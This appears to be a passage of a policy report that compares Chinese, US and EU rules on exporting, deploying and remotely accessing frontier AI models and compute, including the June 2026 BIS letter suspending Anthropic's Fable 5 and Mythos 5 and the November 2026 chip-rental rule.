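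On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless the app sold its US assets to an American company.

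Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its computation reaches 10²⁶ floating-point operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "global leading level".

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. Exporting only some of these can trigger the control. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies to check whether they are exporting any of them separately, even if they never hand over a complete model. The control would therefore cover some know-how that a rule on stored copies of the weights would not.

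According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), a model meets the draft's third test, being at the global leading level, if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft names no ranking body, and the existing ones often disagree.

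With five named criteria, a single ranking body could place up to 50 models in the top ten on at least one criterion. A cheap, popular model might need a licence because of its usage alone, and another could need one for being unusually safe. Whether a model needs a licence would also depend on competitors' models. A model ranked eleventh when the company signs a contract could be ninth by the delivery date, and a model that needs a licence today might not need one after a few rivals release better models.

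These criteria seem better suited to a rule about valuable technology than to one about dangerous technology. ChinaTalk interprets the entries on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and the inclusion of training efficiency supports that interpretation. Other entries better fit the ministry's stated aims of keeping AI safe and under human control. One would prohibit exporting AI-driven technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

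Two further tests depend on a model's training data. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat this test as separate from the one on size, though some press reports merge them. A model is exempt from the important-data test if the important data is lawfully public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several other conditions, such as ensuring that the model does not reproduce it. For Model M, 0.1% would be 30 billion tokens, if the ministry counts in tokens. A model exempt from this test is still subject to the other three.

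The list is not final. Public comment closed on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. They may still change the figures, as they did before the announcement. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) said that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries over several months and had adopted suggestions from a number of companies. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which would stop the thresholds from covering more and more ordinary models. Neither California nor New York has made a similar promise about its 10²⁶ figure.

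### What companies must register now

Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty also covers exports that had begun by then but were not complete. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and four events trigger it:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
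- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity, as Meta's attempted purchase of the start-up Manus might have brought about;
- the ministry specifies some other case, by notice or similar means.

The exporter gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. The ministry told journalists that the exporter must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list (answers reprinted in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Registration is not a licence. Its stated purposes are to learn what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

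The first three triggers concern rights and corporate control, whereas officials said the planned licence would depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a Chinese developer copies its weights to servers in Singapore that it owns and runs directly, with no local subsidiary to license. The first three triggers don't clearly apply, because the developer has sold nothing and its owners are the same. The ministry can close this gap in registration with a notice. Under the final rules, the copy would be an export, although the developer could get an automatic licence because it would still control the servers.

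Handing a copy to a foreign customer is a simpler case. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the transfer is still an export if the provider keeps the intellectual property, because the customer can run the model either way. Giving up custody is therefore enough to make the transfer an export, even if ownership stays in China.

### Model M under both rules

Model M took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the American threshold. If Alder were an American company, it could have sent the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091, though other export rules, such as those on blacklisted customers, would still have applied. If Alder were Chinese, the draft would require a licence, because Model M's 2.4 trillion parameters exceed the limit by a fifth.

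Model M is close to a real case. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. The Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no Chinese model released by 20 October had estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP.

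A compute test alone would therefore have covered no Chinese model. Companies short of chips often use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of a model into many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so adding experts takes little extra computation, although holding them takes more memory. A dense model trained on the same 30 trillion tokens with the same compute as Model M would have only 100 billion parameters and would probably be considerably worse.

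ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better proxy than compute for the Chinese frontier. That is probably true while most leading Chinese companies build models in a similar way, but ChinaTalk also points out that the parameter count is a design choice. Alder could cut its total by about a sixth, to 1.99 trillion, by using fewer experts. If each token still used 100 billion parameters, the training compute would not change, and the model might lose only a little ability. Alder would have to choose the smaller design before training, or remove experts afterwards and repair the damage with some further training.

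The top-ten test guards against this. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article from a Chinese news magazine, gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but ranks among the world's ten best models. A smaller Model M would still need a licence if it ranked in the top ten, but not if it ranked fifteenth. The parameter limit will probably affect more companies soon, because several Chinese developers already have models with around a trillion parameters, and Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

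Each government thus set its thresholds at the level its own companies' best models had reached or soon would. BIS could ignore a model like Model M because American companies had stronger ones, but for China it is close to the most valuable model available. Someone who obtained the weights could do the same things with them whichever country they came from, so neither government's thresholds are good evidence of how dangerous a model is.

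The next table compares what the two regimes would require for a model that each of them covers. The developer is American in the first case and Chinese in the second.

| What the developer does | US rule (never enforced) | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a copy to a Brazilian company | Licence | Licence |
| Puts a copy on its own secure servers in Brazil | No licence | Automatic licence available |
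| Answers Brazilian users' questions from servers at home | No licence | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence available |
| Sends someone weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |

China would also exempt "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone. Officials have not defined "lightweight" in detail, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label alone. A 60-gigabyte distilled model might well qualify because it can run on an expensive desktop computer, yet it could keep much of the original model's ability in one field.

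### Publishing as a form of export

Both regimes exempt already-public weights because nobody can recall the copies. Requiring a licence would burden honest exporters without keeping the weights from anyone.

A government can still stop a first release before the developer posts the file, but the United States chose not to try. Its export regulations count unrestricted posting on the internet as publication, and 4E091 did not cover published weights. An American company could have posted a model trained with 10²⁷ operations for anyone to download, including people in China, without asking BIS for permission.

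In China, a new open release would count as an export. The announcement exempts technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so weights need no further permission once they are out. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua, reported that officials promised automatic licences for new releases of restricted AI technology, so that companies could in effect export as soon as they filed.

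Early practice under the registration duty was lenient. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a social-media account run by the state broadcaster. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, but the releases suggest that officials did not intend to use registration to stop open models. Even an automatic licence, however, gives the ministry a record of each release and a step that it could make harder later. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rule is final.

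Publication exempts only the material the developer has published. 荣 expects the controls to have little practical effect on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed the size limit. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and gets no exemption. Companies that publish weights usually keep their training code and data-processing methods private, so a Chinese developer could still need a licence to show a foreign partner how it trained a model whose weights are public.

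### Does the exemption reward release?

Suppose Alder, as an American company, had wanted to let three Brazilian hospitals run Model M's successor, which is above the US threshold. It would have sent the weights on sealed servers and renewed the key every week. This would have required a licence under 4E091, but posting the weights online, where the hospitals and everyone else could get them, would not have. Critics can fairly object that the rule made it harder to share the weights safely than to publish them.

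Most American companies would have had little incentive to give away a model to avoid paperwork. Alder was unlikely to do so with a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The licence exception also let it share weights with companies from allied countries if the data center was secure. The problem arose mostly with careful recipients from non-allied countries.

The incentive may be stronger for Chinese companies, many of which already give their weights away to win users. ChinaTalk says this openness has earned them trust and worldwide adoption but reduced their revenue. Under the draft, a developer would have to go through a full licence application to sell its weights privately to one foreign bank, but would get an automatic licence to release them publicly. If the application took months, an undecided company might well publish.

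Rules unrelated to exports can also exempt open models. In August 2026, the White House presented a voluntary testing framework that provides for 30 days of early access to advanced closed models but excludes open-weight ones. Park (2026), in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, argues that this gives a competitive advantage to developers who publish their weights. The advantage is probably small while testing is voluntary, but excluding open-weight models is strange because nobody can undo their release.

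Regulators could reduce the incentive to publish weights by making careful sharing easier. BIS could have extended its exception to any recipient outside embargoed countries that met the security standard, and China could offer automatic licences for copies on sealed hardware. Regulators could instead require permission for a first release. In the United States, that requirement would almost certainly face a challenge on free-speech grounds. It would also restrict open models, which have benefits.

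*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains what is at stake for businesses in India, where many developers build on Chinese models. With the weights, a company can run a model on its own machines, keep its data in-house, control its costs and adapt the model to its work. No foreign government can switch off the company's copy, which matters more in a country with no frontier developer of its own. Outside researchers also benefit from access to weights. The experiment that removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, and showed how fragile such safeguards can be, was possible because Meta had published the weights.

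Defenders of open weights also argue that regulators should consider only the danger a release adds. They say that if a similar model is already public, releasing another adds little danger, and banning it mostly hurts honest users. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government first gather good evidence through audits and disclosure, then use it to judge policies on such models.

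This argument is strong for the large majority of releases, which are no more capable than the best public models. It does not support exempting the rare release that gives the public a dangerous ability for the first time. 4E091 applied the same reasoning to closed models by exempting those weaker than the best published model, but it also exempted the publication that raised that level. A more consistent rule would require developers to state, before a first release, whether their model clearly exceeded every public model in a few named fields, such as virology or cyberattack. Most developers could answer no in an afternoon. The rest would need capability tests, which have weaknesses, but only for a few models a year.

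China's draft has part of such a check. The easy route for open-source releases requires a licence, and a company can't get one for prohibited technology. So on a natural reading, a developer could not publish a tool that met the thresholds in the entry on malicious code. It is much less clear whether that entry would cover a general-purpose model that can write such code.

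## Giving outsiders access to a model

Most people who use a frontier model send questions to a server and never receive the weights. Some laws apply as soon as a developer gives outsiders this kind of access. In June 2026 the US government also tried to use export law to control such access to two of Anthropic's Claude models.

### Deployment and market placement

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The text on Counsel Stack defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a hospital a chatbot account and giving a company a full copy of the weights therefore trigger the same report, although the company gets far more access.

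Suppose Alder licenses Model M's successor to Cedar, which plans to open it to the public six months later. Alder's report is due when it licenses the model, because that makes the model available to a third party. Cedar doesn't have to report when it opens the model to the public, because it didn't train the model and so isn't a frontier developer.

The exemption for outside evaluators covers any access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could give 50,000 customers a "preview", collect their comments and try to claim the exemption by calling this an evaluation. SB 53 also does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a company with the same owner counts.

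The EU AI Act's equivalent is "placing on the market". This happens when a provider first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Under the European Commission's guidelines, online access, a download and a copy on a customer's own machines all count. If Alder offers Model M only in the United States and clearly rules out distribution in the EU, it has no duties as a provider under the Act. If Elm then builds Model M into a product and sells it in the EU, Elm becomes the provider.

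### Use inside the company

Neither term normally covers a developer's own use of a model, which may go on for months before any outsider has access. SB 53 partly fills this gap. It requires large frontier developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks and to send risk summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" also covers a developer's own use, and a critical safety incident can involve a model that no outsider has used.

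Smaller frontier developers do not have to assess internal use. Alder, which has revenue of $60 million, could run Model M's successor internally for a year without telling the state or the public anything about its risks, as long as no reportable incident occurred. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach.

EU law is less clear. A recital of the AI Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, under certain conditions, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret the law but impose no duties. The same recital also excludes models from the definition of "general-purpose" before market placement if they are used only for research, development and prototyping. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that does much of its AI research.

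Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but they owe the AI Office a full report only when they are about to place the model on the market. The code therefore covers internal use worst when a company plans to keep the model for itself rather than release it in Europe.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

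HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports as needing a licence. Deemed exports included releases to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

Officials call this an "is informed" letter. It lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

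Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain the specific security concern in the letter. For the government's account, Rozenshtein cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused.

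According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem, a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks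 a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the particular technique, because outsiders can check whether other models find the same flaws. It reveals less about what else the jailbreak might have unlocked, since a narrow demonstration can be a sign of a wider weakness. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle that question.

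### How the controls ended

Lutnick wrote in a second letter on June 26 that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

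The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the public version. Mythos, the less restricted model, came back first. Anthropic had planned to give it only to selected organisations, so the government could list who would have it.

Before restoring Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated June 30. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

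Anthropic said Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations and that the company would coordinate with the government before expanding access to other partners in the United States and abroad (MLex, 2026). The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had meanwhile sued the government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was integral to its product. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm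 that represented it. No judge ruled on whether the government had the power it claimed.

### Is an answer an export?

Rozenshtein separates three things that an export control might cover: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

| Object of control | What the foreign person gets | Whom the control affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy, or a direct view of the file | Recipients of copies and staff who can open the file | Misses ordinary users |
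| Outputs | Text or code | Users whose answers contain controlled information | Someone must identify those answers |
| Access | The ability to ask questions | Every foreign user | May not be an export |

Model weights fit export law best, and Harvard Law Review agrees that letting a foreign employee work with them directly is probably a "release" of technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to them would mostly affect foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and make it harder for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

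Outputs are a more promising target for export controls if the government fears cyberattacks. If Fable explained how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might count as "technology" under export law, and the user would clearly have received it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the user has "seen" the model.

However, it covers only those answers. A request to translate a recipe is not an export just because another user might ask for an exploit. To justify banning all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also restricted the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or identifying any controlled item that they would help someone build.

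Suppose a user in Lyon sends Fable a question and gets a harmless answer. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so if those are in the United States, only the answer crosses the border. The government must then argue that the exchange revealed the model to the user. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, calls this argument a considerable stretch, because the user sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

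BIS had also consistently held that using software remotely through a cloud service is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, cites BIS advisory opinions to this effect from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the article appeared. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance on rented computing power, in which BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

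The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation. If a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to train a similar one, it may in time gain much of what the weights would have given it. Anthropic has issued similar warnings about Chinese companies.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which is translated from a program's source code. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from it, though the work is slow and difficult. Yet giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release.

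The analogy works well for a foreign user in Boston but less well for one in Lyon, because sending object code abroad is still an export of software. For the user in Lyon, the better argument is that Fable's users never receive a program. Distillation is a good reason to restrict mass extraction, but it doesn't give users the original weights either, so it is a weak reason to treat each question they ask as an export.

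In the letter, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Legion's staff in Canada. Mondaq's article accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about the listed countries, but it finds no precedent for using the rule this broadly.

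The letter's other basis was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Sanctions law is another possible basis for restricting access, and the Treasury already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute prohibits controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers fall into that category. The Harvard essay considers sanctions law an even weaker legal basis than export law.

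Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, which sounds more favourable than the Harvard essay's "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Both express doubt that ordinary remote use of a model is an export. On the public record, that doubt looks well founded, though there seems to be a much stronger case that some individual answers are exports.

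### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, but the text covers any item subject to US export controls.

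Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access means a foreign person's use of such an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. It counts only if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A foreign student in Boston using a model on a server in Virginia would fit the definition, as would the user in Lyon. If the weights count as an item under export law, the bill would remove most of the doubt about whether BIS could regulate access to them.

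Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law falls short. The bill is good evidence of this but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. BIS had lobbied for the bill, but in November it went ahead with limits on remote access to chips without waiting for it.

The bill sets no threshold for models, and its definition does not mention training compute, tested abilities or what rival models can do. The secretary would have to brief congressional committees on planned regulations but would not need their approval. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column, criticises the bill as too broad and offers a sensible way to narrow it, in which the case for a licence grows stronger as a transaction hands over more lasting capability. A transfer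 of weights would usually need a licence, while ordinary use of a monitored service usually would not.

The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It is not among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as going into the defence bill. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

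### A letter as a trigger

A letter takes effect quickly. Anthropic shut the models down the same evening, whereas BIS gave companies four months to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A letter can also target specific models, so BIS did not have to define a class of dangerous models and risk including dozens of harmless ones. Because Anthropic still held the weights, it could switch access off and later restore it.

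But it was unclear what had triggered the control. The four House members asked whether other public models had the same ability, what would lead the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Another developer could not have told from the letter whether its own model was at risk. Kessler also told Congress that the letter did not go through an interagency review, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for individual licences.

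Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards the government might have been using. An incremental-risk standard would restrict a model that gives an adversary substantially more than other available models do, while a capability standard would restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Hoefer notes that the capability standard is much easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model.

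If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, neither standard explains the letter. Fable would have added little under the incremental standard, and GPT-5.5 should have faced the same restriction under the capability standard. The government could still have had a good reason, such as secret evidence that the jailbreak went further, but a published threshold would have required it to give that reason. CAISI already tests frontier models before release but, as Hoefer points out, the government has no public standard connecting the results to particular restrictions.

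Nationality was also an unworkable condition for access to a public service. A provider can't determine citizenship from a customer's payment details and internet address. It could mistake an American on holiday in Paris for a foreigner, or a French engineer on a work visa in Boston for an American. Suppose Alder has a million users, 300,000 of them foreign persons, and can classify 95% of each group correctly. It would still give 15,000 foreign persons access without a licence and block 35,000 people entitled to it. With criminal penalties for mistakes, a company would reasonably turn the service off for everyone.

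Both models came back under conditions that Anthropic could apply. For Mythos, the government approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort individual users. This approach suits a hospital such as Dunmore but not a consumer chatbot. For Fable, the public model, the visible change was a filter on one kind of request, which worked the same way for every user. The filter restricted outputs, whereas the letter had restricted access.

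Since then the government has relied mostly on cooperation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. President Trump's June 2 order had already called for a voluntary framework for early government access to closed models, which the White House presented in August. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take the voluntary route. A developer may therefore feel obliged to take part, even though no rule specifies which models would prompt a letter.

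Congress has not yet supplied such a rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill that would expand incident reporting. It also mentions a business group's call for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

BIS could act sooner. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, the agency could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category of the export list. Every developer would then know the threshold. Publishing a control takes time, so an emergency letter would still be useful when officials discover a serious problem after release. The letter could expire after, say, 30 days unless BIS published the ability that concerned it and the test it had used, and applied that test to comparable models from other companies. Officials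 might have to withhold details of a working jailbreak, but they could state what kind of attack it made possible and how much help it gave beyond what already available models provide.

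## Renting out computing power

A customer who rents AI chips over the internet never takes possession of them, just as Fable's users never received its weights. BIS had long held that such a customer receives no export, so Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals of this kind.

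### How the gap opened

BIS took this view of rented computing power in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese cloud company then needed a licence to buy these chips for a site in Malaysia, but the text did not address a Malaysian company that bought the same chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

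An article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that data centers then went up in China's neighbours to serve Chinese demand, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips into China, but companies had less reason to smuggle them when they could rent computing power from these data centers.

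Rented computing power was never entirely outside the controls. BIS had warned that supplying chips to a foreign rental company might need a licence if the supplier knew that models trained on them would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another embargoed country, though a supplier would seldom know this.

### The 12 million threshold

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates a control on how foreign data centers use advanced chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers these chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data center that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the chips' summed performance ratings). BIS reviews applications case by case.

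A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore covered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes entities merely located in those countries, but BIS's summary refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents.

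At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review puts the equivalent at 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five 72-chip racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold, though that limit covered shipments of chips, not access to them.

Because TPP is a rate, the threshold measures how much capacity a customer can use at once, not how much computing it does in total. A covered company that rented 800 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for five years would not, even though it could do about 1,600 times as much computation.

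BIS says it wants to deny covered companies enough computing power to train or run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. At the speed the European Commission assumes, 757 H100s would take a month to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, ten months for 10²⁵ and more than eight years for 10²⁶. The threshold is very low for a rule about training frontier models. It is easier to justify as a limit on running them, since 757 H100s could hold 12 full copies of Model M. It also provides a margin against customers who split their rentals.

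The rule partly addresses splitting by adding up access across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and that a digital link is enough for them to count as linked. A large cloud company therefore can't avoid the threshold by renting a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of ten connected sites.

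A customer might still match Model M's training compute by renting from ten unconnected companies. If each supplied 700 H100s, and the customer's own software trained one model across all 7,000 with no loss of efficiency, this would take two months. It is unclear whether that software would make the sites "linked", and each operator would know only about its own 700 chips. If BIS learns that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of restricted use, it can respond with an "is informed" letter, the instrument it used against Anthropic.

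### An amount and a share

Suppose Fir, a data center company in Norway, has 4,000 H100s and rents 400 to each of two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent. Each subsidiary has access to 6.33 million TPP, about half the threshold. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting the access that covered companies receive together, which gives:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600

The arrangement therefore needs a licence. An operator might argue that each tenant has its own allowance, because BIS's preamble refers in one place to "an entity", but the argument looks weak if the tenants share a parent company.

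BIS also applies an older test, which it derives from the 2023 control. BIS requires a licence if a covered company is a data center's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the center's total compute. Fir's two tenants have 20%, so they do not meet this test even if BIS counts them as one company.

The next table compares the two tests, treating all the covered companies at a site as one user.

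| H100s at the site | H100s rented to covered companies | Aggregate TPP | More than 12 million? | Share | More than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | 60% | Yes |
| 4,000 | 800 | 12.67 million | Yes | 20% | No |
| 4,000 | 2,400 | 38 million | Yes | 60% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 633 million | Yes | 40% | No |

The 12 million test sets an absolute threshold based on what the customer can do with the chips, regardless of what else the data center contains. The 50% test is based on a share of the asset, so it identifies data centers that mainly serve a covered company. The share is a much worse measure of danger. The covered companies in the last row could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months and still be under 50%, while the 600 chips in the first row would take more than ten years.

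An operator can also lower its tenants' share of capacity by enlarging the site. If Fir had rented 2,400 of its 4,000 H100s to Chinese tenants, it could lower their share from 60% to 48% by installing another 1,000 for other customers. The share also depends on whether it is measured against installed capacity or capacity in use. If only 1,500 of Fir's chips were in use, the two subsidiaries would have 20% of the installed capacity but 53% of the capacity in use.

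The share test catches some sites that the absolute test misses. The two thresholds are equal for a site with about 1,515 H100s, half of which provide 12 million TPP. At a smaller site, a covered company can rent most of the chips without reaching the absolute threshold. A small site built for one Chinese customer may also be a way to give that customer access to chips it could not buy, so it is reasonable to check such sites.

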